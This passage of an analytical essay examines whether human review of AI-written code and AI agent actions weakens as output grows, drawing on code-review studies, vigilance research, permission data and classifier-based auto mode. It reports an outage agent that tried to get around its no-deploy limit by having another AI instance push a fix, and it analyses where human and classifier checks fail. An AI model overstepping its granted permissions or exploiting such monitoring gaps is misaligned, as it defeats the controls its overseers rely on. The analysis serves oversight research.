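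Trust in AI may still have influenced how the company handled its backlog. Managers could have hired more reviewers or accepted slower merging. Letting software approve changes instead makes sense only if they thought the software was good enough, so trust may have affected that decision more than it affected any reviewer's daily habits.

### AI-written changes got no less human review

The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by the end of the study about 90% of all pull requests had the label. If reviewers trusted AI's work more than their colleagues', labelled pull requests should have received less attention. He et al. compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests, controlling for author, month and size.

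After June 2025, labelled pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to have engaged with AI-written changes at least as much as with others. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the controls for size don't capture.

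This is evidence against the idea that reviewers were approving AI's work with little scrutiny, but it doesn't rule out complacency. A reviewer who becomes careless may become careless about everything, and because the comparison controls for the month, it would miss a decline that affected both groups equally. Coverage did fall across the company.

### Reverts and later fixes stayed flat

If less review let more faulty code through, the most visible sign would be more reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level by April 2026, but in the same model all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

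He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within seven days of merging a labelled change than after merging an unlabelled one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which a defect in the first change should not affect. Authors were therefore more active in general after merging AI-written changes, not especially in making repairs.

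Both results count against a sudden drop in quality. They are less informative about slower damage, because they miss outages, code that becomes harder to maintain and defects that nobody has found. The follow-up check also misses fixes made by a colleague or made a month later. Reverts don't measure comprehension, and because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, a decline in human attention could both raise the number of faults and lower the number of reverts.

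He and colleagues studied one company with a public target and no limit on AI spending, so they treat its productivity gain as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. The effect on review could be larger or smaller elsewhere, depending on how strictly each organisation requires approval.

### Open-source AI projects kept their coverage

Bodkin and colleagues studied work closer to AI research, in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Most of these organisations develop AI, and the rest are larger organisations, such as Microsoft and Apache, with notable AI projects. The researchers compared January–March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025–June 2026. They counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of a pull request's opening, so that older and newer pull requests had the same amount of time to receive them.

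AI tools often leave traces, such as a credit line in a saved change or a pull request from an agent's own account. By April–June 2026, about 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The share involving AI is at least that high, because some tools leave no traces and some ways of merging code erase them. The group without traces therefore also contains AI-written work.

Bodkin and colleagues made a separate group of 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. They describe these accounts as using automation to submit large numbers of changes, but they selected them by volume alone and did not establish whether AI wrote the code.

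| Measure | Type of pull request | Jan–Mar 2024 | Oct 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a human review | No AI trace | 77–78% | 82% | 79% |
| | AI trace | none found | 71% | 71% |
| | Fleet account | 44–55% | 43% | 20% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | No AI trace | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| | AI trace | none found | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| | Fleet account | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose to 2.8 times its early-2024 level. Review coverage stayed near 80% for pull requests without AI traces, but comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. If reviewers had kept reviewing the same number of lines just as carefully, coverage would have fallen below 30%. This is a stronger form of the pattern at He and colleagues' company, because review depth fell roughly in proportion to the growth in volume while formal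 coverage barely changed. Many projects probably require an approval before merging, which would keep coverage high.

Based on the study's monthly figures, about two-thirds of the fall in comments per line comes from longer pull requests and a third from people commenting less on each one. Reviewed pull requests without an AI trace averaged about 370 lines in early 2024 and about 600 in April–June 2026, while comments per pull request fell from about 1.4 to 1.1.

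How much attention this represents depends on what the extra lines are. Bodkin and colleagues include software-generated files and code copied from other projects in their line count, and reviewers may never have read these closely. If AI mostly adds repetitive tests, fewer comments per line would be unremarkable. If it adds ordinary program logic, reviewers have much more to understand and are saying slightly less about it. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems about right.

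The study has no data between April 2024 and September 2025, so it can't show when the decline began. By October 2025, comments per thousand lines on work without AI traces had fallen by 28%, when traceable AI use was still around 3%. Untraceable tools, such as autocomplete and chatbots, may have contributed. The rate then fell gradually from 2.9 to 1.8 over the next eight months. It also fell by about half in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, so new projects entering the data can't fully explain the decline.

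The proportional account predicts a gradual decline, although an average across many projects could hide sudden drops at different times in different projects. Following individual projects month by month would show whether such drops occurred.

### Pull requests that merged without another person's review

In June 2026, no person other than the author reviewed 29% of merged pull requests with AI traces (about 2,800 of 9,697), compared with 21% of those without. The rate for pull requests with AI traces varied a good deal from month to month, reaching 38% in February.

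These figures give the busiest repositories the most weight. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of core contributors instead, the difference disappeared, and both kinds of work had a review rate of about 78% in June. The extra unreviewed AI work therefore seems to come mainly from projects that merge many pull requests per person. In most projects, as in He and colleagues' company, people don't appear to have singled out AI-written changes for less review.

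By contrast, about 80% of fleet accounts' merged pull requests in June 2026 went unreviewed. These accounts' share of merged work had also grown, from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in April–June 2026. Across all three groups, review coverage fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet accounts it was 77% at both dates, so the whole decline came from them.

Coverage can therefore fall without any reviewer becoming busier or more trusting, if a kind of work that never had much review grows faster than everything else. Among repositories active throughout, 44% of fleet pull requests still had a human review in June 2026, not far below the early-2024 level, so much of the drop to 20% must have come from fleet work in other repositories. An organisation that tracks only its overall coverage could mistake such a shift for reviewer fatigue.

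An engineer may have read a pull request that is recorded as unreviewed, because the record can depend on whose account opened it. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug. If the agent opens the pull request from its own account, the engineer's approval counts as a review by another person. If the engineer runs the agent on their own computer and opens the pull request themselves, they become its author, and their reading doesn't count as a review, however careful it was.

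He and colleagues exclude pull requests from automated accounts, so the roughly 32% that received no human review at their company all came from developers' accounts. The developer may have read all of the change or none of it, but no second person formally checked it. In both datasets, coverage measures whether a second account belonging to a person was involved.

### Where human steps hold output back

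A company whose reviewers fall behind can also keep requiring human work and accept that it will finish software more slowly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a pattern consistent with this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

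The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that complete a task alone. The table gives output 21–30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of its earlier level. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for people to use. Agents that work alone have no separate release estimate because they can't publish releases.

| Output | Agents working alongside a developer | All three kinds of tool combined |
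|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as review, coordination and design decisions. If human effort at a stage stays the same, extra input from the previous stage helps less and less. How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on how easily AI output can replace human effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort.

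In the model, multiplying the input to a stage by *A* multiplies that stage's output by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to more input. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, a 1% increase in input initially raises output by 0.5%. Doubling the input raises output by 21%, and unlimited input would raise it by only 26%, because the remaining human work would limit output.

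The model assumes that, unless a stage is fully automated, AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it. He and colleagues' company merged more changes without human review, but a company in the model can't do this. The results therefore don't show that organisations insist on review when it slows them down.

Demirer and colleagues also infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of output, without measuring review. Most of the increase in output disappears before a colleague would normally see the work. With agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rise 8.4 times but pull requests opened rise only 1.7 times. The person directing the agent may be checking its output and discarding much of it, or the agent may be writing longer code to do the same job. Review by colleagues can explain only the smaller gap between pull requests and releases, and that gap may instead arise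 because teams keep their old release schedule and put more changes into each release.

The estimated increase in releases was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for the other two tools, with wide margins of error. Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new applications during their first three months. Some of the extra code may therefore have had little value.

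The two studies are compatible because they cover different points in the process. A company can let changes merge without human review and still not release software any faster, if testing, planning or finding customers takes as long as before. He et al. have no release data for their company, so they can't tell whether bypassing review got more software to customers.

The size of the review problem also depends on how output is measured. If review time stayed fixed and reviewers read just as carefully, the combined figures from Demirer and colleagues would imply that reviewers could cover 77% of releases, 40% of pull requests or 6% of lines of code. A manager who counts releases may think reviewers can nearly keep up, even though the amount of code they would have to read has grown seventeenfold.

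## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors as volume and routine grow

Counts of reviews, comments and lines measure how much reviewing people do, but not whether they would notice a mistake. To test that, researchers need to know where the mistakes are, and the surest way is to plant them. Psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1940s, using simulated radar, medical images and flight simulators. People miss more when they have been watching for a long time, when there is rarely anything to find, and when they are supervising a machine that usually works. These effects develop at different speeds, so they are relevant to whether review fails early or late.

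### Attention over a session

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth designed a "clock test", which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, about 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one or two hours without a break, while others rested for half an hour between two half-hour sessions.

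Participants missed more skips after the first half hour and kept missing them, but those who took the break recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

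*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) notes that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a rest, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a target from everything else, become more reluctant to report something doubtful, or stop paying attention for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies that point to reluctance and lapses of attention. In code review, reluctance would mean noticing an odd line and letting it pass.

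According to the National Academies chapter, people also detect fewer targets when items arrive faster, and their attention usually declines more steeply over time, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. A reviewer who has to check twice as many changes an hour would therefore probably miss more errors, even if the AI's error rate did not rise.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to code. Reviewers set their own pace, and code is more varied than a moving pointer. Experiments with more complex tasks have had mixed results. In one, people monitored three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed some signals.

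If the decline in code review is about as large as the one Mackworth found, fatigue alone would not undo the benefit of moving staff onto review. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in the first half hour and 70% after that. Over four hours without a break, the reviewer would catch about 71% of the errors in the code covered, but would cover eight times as much code as in half an hour.

### Errors that rarely appear

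Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images for a target miss it much more often when it rarely appears. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut the target's frequency from 50% of images to 1%.

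Experts doing their normal work show a similar effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied 14 breast-imaging radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine screening under fictitious names. They added them so slowly that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

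The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one reader. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole difference. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since a three-hour laboratory session should have made the readers worse.

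Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors even as fewer errors get through. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500, but only 3 if there were 10. If AI errors became rarer in the same way, fewer would reach the codebase, even though reviewers would be four times as likely to miss each one. With eight times as much output, the number missed would rise from 3 to 24, still below 35. A laboratory's defect count could therefore fall while its reviewers became much worse at catching an unusual, serious error.

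The overall error rate may also hide how rare each kind of error is. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, and found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, the detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% for the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer may similarly see a missing test every day but a subtly invalid experiment only once a year.

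Part of the effect may come from wandering attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some participants and in half for the others. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If that holds for code, a reviewer who almost never finds an error will stop concentrating, and the effects of fatigue will be hard to separate from the effects of errors being rare.

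Reviewers may also keep habits they formed when errors were common. The National Academies chapter describes several studies in which people who trained with frequent targets later did better than people who trained with rare ones, however common targets were in the test. Engineers who worked with an error-prone early model might therefore stay alert for a while after it improves, while colleagues who join later would have less reason to expect errors. These habits would delay the decline in error detection, which would come as newer staff replaced the early engineers.

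### Supervising a reliable machine

Complacency is failing to check an automated system closely enough because it seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. Participants caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected its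 failures well in either condition.

The view that understanding falls only later relies mainly on complacency, but in the simulator complacency took minutes to develop, not months. A delay of months in a laboratory would need a further explanation, such as engineers setting aside time to check a new system carefully before they return to their other work. The experiment also suggests that volume can cause complacency. An engineer who directs several agents while approving their changes has competing tasks all day, whereas an engineer with one agent may have few. Higher output could therefore reduce checking long before anyone has a good statistical reason to trust the AI.

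### Code review under load

The best independent evidence about load in code review predates coding agents. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spread over five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the order of those two files for about half the participants. Nobody told the participants about the planted defects.

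| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that left out one case described in the documentation | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" statement, which made the program apply the wrong shipping rate | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the first defect was statistically significant. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet about three-quarters of them thought a defect's position had not affected whether they found it. Reviewers may therefore not notice when their attention has slipped.

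Attention in this experiment fell within a single review of about 250 lines, with no AI involved and no record of good results to build trust. That fits the proportional account, especially as AI makes pull requests longer. But the experiment varied only a file's position, not the size of the change or the number of reviews in a day, so it doesn't show how much further attention would fall under a heavier load.

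In practice, reviewers do seem to cover less of a larger change. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that each additional file in a pull request cuts the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds over a wide range, going from 5 files to 15 cuts the odds by about 60%. A file that had a 20% chance of a comment would then have a 9% chance. Reviewers would comment on about 1.4 files per pull request instead of 1, but those files would be a much smaller share of the change. This resembles what He and colleagues found at the company they studied, where reviewers had a fixed capacity for commenting and approved much of the extra work without comment.

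But comments don't reliably show whether reviewers catch defects. *Does Order Matter?* also found that over 57% of the files near the top of a pull request, which receive the most comments, later needed bug fixes. Reviewers often comment on style or ask for clarification, and they may comment more on difficult code, which is likely to have more bugs anyway. Most reviews provide even less evidence, since only 20–26% of pull requests from ordinary accounts in the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied received comments on specific lines.

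Developers report that reviewing AI-written code tires them. Those surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described fatigue that led to shallow or missed reviews. In the same survey, 62% agreed that reviewing now feels less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found it draining to work out what code was for when there was no human author to ask. A night's rest may not relieve this fatigue, because it comes from disliking the work.

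*3100 Opinions* also proposes that reviewers read less deeply when AI code looks plausible and more deeply when they distrust AI. Plausible code could therefore weaken review from the start, while distrust could keep review thorough until reviewers' experience with AI makes them less wary. No one has measured the size of either effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and tendency to defer to automation.

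### Anthropic's planted commands

The largest experiment on how people supervise AI agents concerns permission prompts, not code review. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can require its user's approval before running each command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced it would make auto mode the default for most of its individual and small-team plans. Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the experiment as part of the case for the change.

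Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

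The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Having a person check every command as well as the classifier would therefore have added very little, raising the number stopped from 937 to 943.

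Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, testers who approved quickly without reading may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

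The low starting catch rate matters at least as much as the drop. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they could have become tired or built up much trust during it. They may have already formed a habit of approving prompts while using similar tools, or they may never have read such prompts carefully. The first explanation would fit the delayed account, but the second would fit neither account, because a check that people never performed can't decline. Following new users from their first day would help distinguish the two explanations.

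People are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were in this experiment. The testers had no codebase to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in an artificial environment could do real harm. Even so, the rate is so low that this may not explain all of it. Approving a command also differs from reviewing research. A command takes a few seconds to read and its danger is often visible in the text, whereas a flawed experiment may look sound until someone works through its reasoning. Participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, who had been asked to review code, found each defect about half the time. People may therefore do better when they see checking as the task rather than an interruption.

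Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting auto mode and reports that business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Hiding the purpose from testers and having a vendor record their decisions reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it, because Anthropic chose the comparison. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It said auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to it might be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the classifier outperforms people who approve prompts in the usual way.

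Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. As judged by an AI model, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, though, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work they did in each.

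### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve them by reflex. But a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were safe and useful. The rate also leaves out commands that users have given standing permission, since those never produce a prompt. The planted commands are much stronger evidence because users should have refused every one.

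The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A user may reject a plan without having found an error, because they prefer another approach, but the rate still suggests that people engage more with some requests than with others. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user is trying to achieve, so the user is more likely to have an opinion about them.

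For AI research, this could mean that people keep arguing about which experiments to run long after they have stopped checking how agents run them. They would then understand the purpose of the work well but its details poorly. A laboratory could take advantage of this by asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions, but an agent can still implement a sound plan incorrectly. For example, it might test a model on data from the model's training set, and someone who had only approved the plan would not know.

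### Early and late causes

Fatigue within a session is a reason to expect an early loss. It can begin on the first day that output rises enough to make people review for longer or faster, and it doesn't depend on a history of good results. It goes away with rest, so it can't by itself explain why review would collapse after a year of working well. On the proportional account, fatigue would make the loss somewhat larger than the shortage of hours implies, because each hour of review would catch fewer errors.

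Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, which points to a later loss, because errors become rare only as AI systems make fewer mistakes. If the error rate stayed the same, output could grow eightfold without this effect. Reviewers are also more likely to become complacent as a system proves reliable, although the flight-simulator result suggests that competing work can make them complacent quickly. For code, the evidence for an early loss is more direct, since Fregnan and colleagues tested people reviewing code. The evidence for a later loss comes mostly from radiology, laboratory searches and flight simulators.

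The decline in Anthropic's experiment could have any of these causes. After 50 prompts, a tester has been working for a while, has seen almost nothing dangerous and has watched the agent behave well. Giving some testers a half-hour break before the planted command would help separate the causes. If they then caught it as often as testers early in a session did, fatigue would be the likely explanation. If the break made no difference, rarity or trust would be more likely. Having other testers check prompts without a coding task would test whether competing work was responsible.

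A laboratory could run a similar test on its own reviewers by planting known defects in AI-written changes and removing the defects before the changes are merged. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted cases as a routine quality check. The laboratory would need to repeat the test as output grew, and record how long each reviewer had been working and how recently they had found a real error.

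The test is hard to run in practice because planted errors must stay rare. If they became common, reviewers would start looking for them, and the test would overstate how much they normally catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory needs about 93 planted errors in each period it compares. If it plants them in no more than 1% of changes, its reviewers must check about 9,300 changes per period. That takes a little over nine weeks at 1,000 reviews a week, or almost two years at 100 a week.

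## Tracing how permission to skip review is given, extended and withdrawn

Review can weaken without anyone intending it, when reviewers are tired or errors are rare. People also give up review on purpose, such as when an engineer clicks "don't ask again" or a company changes its rules. These decisions leave a record of dates and settings that helps show whether people hand over checking gradually or all at once, and whether they take it back when something goes wrong.

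### How Anthropic hands over review

Incremental delegation means handing work over in small steps, each of which looks safe given the last. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described such a process at the company in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026). He reported that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and that an internal agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code, so Anthropic changed its review process to remove that limit.

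Security reviews of new projects show the steps most clearly. Anthropic first built a tool in which Claude read a project's design document, looked for vulnerabilities and suggested fixes. This saved the application security team most of its time. The company then gave the tool access to internal policies, past decisions and related systems. Once the security team was confident that Claude assessed risk accurately, it let other teams approve their own projects when Claude rated the risk low enough. Claude now decides which projects need a security specialist, so if it wrongly rates a project as low-risk, the person most likely to notice the error doesn't review it.

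At Anthropic, new AI code reviewers start in "shadow mode", in which a person has to approve their comments. The security team also tests them by trying to slip malicious changes past them. Once people trust a reviewer, it can work with less supervision, to a degree that depends on the code. Anthropic divides its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical parts, though some whole codebases still require strict human approval. For other code, agents can approve changes. Anthropic logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes.

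Clinton doesn't say how much code falls into each risk level, how long shadow mode lasts or how large the sample is, so readers can't work out Anthropic's human review coverage. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but those comments seem to come mainly from AI reviewers, which now have to write a proof of each problem they report. Substantive review could have fallen over the same period under the definition used for He and colleagues' company, which counts only comments from people.

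Clinton also estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site and missed the rest. All of these bugs were hard cases, since they had got past the checks in place at the time.

When a company hands over review in small steps, the effect of each step is hard to measure, even with good records. Suppose 5% of merged changes contain a serious defect, and each step raises that rate by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, from 5% to 5.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to examine about 31,000 changes from before the step and as many from after it. Ten such steps would raise the rate to 13%, which the company could detect with about 200 changes from each period. A company that compares each step only with the one before will therefore probably miss the increase,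 but could detect it easily if it had kept a sample from before it started delegating.

One of Anthropic's agents investigates outages and can propose fixes but not deploy them. After a model upgrade, it tried to get around this limit by asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that companies should restrict what agents can access and do, rather than rely on the agents' instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do. The upgrade had changed the agent's behaviour, so its earlier good record was a poor guide. Anthropic responded by paying more attention to agents' identities and permissions, and messages between agents are now routine there.

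### Users who approve less but interrupt more

Individual users also let Claude Code act without their approval more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

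Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work Claude does until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic prefers to read these figures as a sign that users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight depends on being in a position to intervene when it matters. Users let Claude run unchecked in twice as many sessions, which could also mean that they become neglectful. But the rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, because someone who has stopped paying attention has little reason to interrupt.

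But turns may also be longer for experienced users, giving them more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to about 5 actions by Claude in novices' sessions and about 12 in experts'. Expertise in that study means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. If turns also lengthened from 5 to 12 actions as users gained experience with Claude Code, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though users interrupted a larger share of turns.

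Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they would supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

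The study of expertise better supports the idea of well-aimed supervision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that people who understand their field can hand more to the agent and still steer it well.

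This result follows partly from how expertise was measured. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based on signals such as what the user asked it to verify and who corrected whom, so someone who supervised well was more likely to count as an expert. The study also doesn't test whether users could explain the code, and a biologist could notice that a program's output was wrong without knowing what the program did.

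Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff reduced their interventions from an average of 5.4 per Claude Code session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. These figures are consistent with Claude needing less help. But Anthropic used Claude to judge whether tasks succeeded, so they could also result from staff and Claude missing the same errors.

People are less involved when work is harder to follow. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. Neither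 reason for lower involvement would make the result easier to understand later.

Experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise Claude more than they have stopped supervising it. It is still unclear whether the new method catches as many errors, because Anthropic's planted-command experiment tested people who were approving prompts. To find out, researchers would need to plant errors in auto-approved sessions and record whether experienced users interrupt in time.

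### Permissions that stay in place

Users can also give Claude Code standing permission to run certain shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for tools such as Python that are almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. If these are shares of all active users, most users who created a rule granted very broad permission, and fewer than 2% of active users had only narrow rules.

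The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have been about 25% six months earlier and would reach 75% by the end of 2026, though growth has to slow as fewer users remain without a rule. This steady growth doesn't look like a sudden collapse of review.

The increase doesn't have to mean that trust was growing, either. A rule stays in a settings file until someone removes it. If nobody removed any, an increase of one percentage point a week would require only about 2% of the remaining users to add a rule each week. Permissions could keep accumulating even if people's opinion of Claude never changed, because people can grant one in a moment of impatience and then forget that it exists.

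By June, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely out of annoyance with the prompts, regardless of how reliable they thought Claude was.

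Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the prompts, suspends permission rules broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code until the user switches modes. It also automatically goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Permission to skip review has continued to widen across users as a whole. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its own work in Claude Code. The default in Claude Code changed in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow. It also plans to extend the default to large organisations, after notifying their administrators.

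### When good results loosen review more than bad results tighten it

A trust ratchet is a process in which good results loosen review more than bad results tighten it. The comparison has to cover a period of time, because bad results are usually rarer than good ones. Suppose a team cuts its review coverage by 3 percentage points after every month without a serious error and raises it by 10 points after a month with one. With one bad month a year, coverage falls by 33 points and rises by 10, so the team ends the year with 23 points less coverage, even though it responds much more strongly to a bad month than to a good one.

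If a fraction *p* of months are bad, review coverage stays level only when each bad month raises it by (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as each good month lowers it. With one bad month in twelve, that is 11 times as much. Falling coverage can be reasonable, since an AI system that makes fewer errors needs less checking. The reviewer in the earlier trust model responds to evidence by requiring about twice as many clean checks after one failure. A ratchet is worrying when people loosen review further than the evidence justifies.

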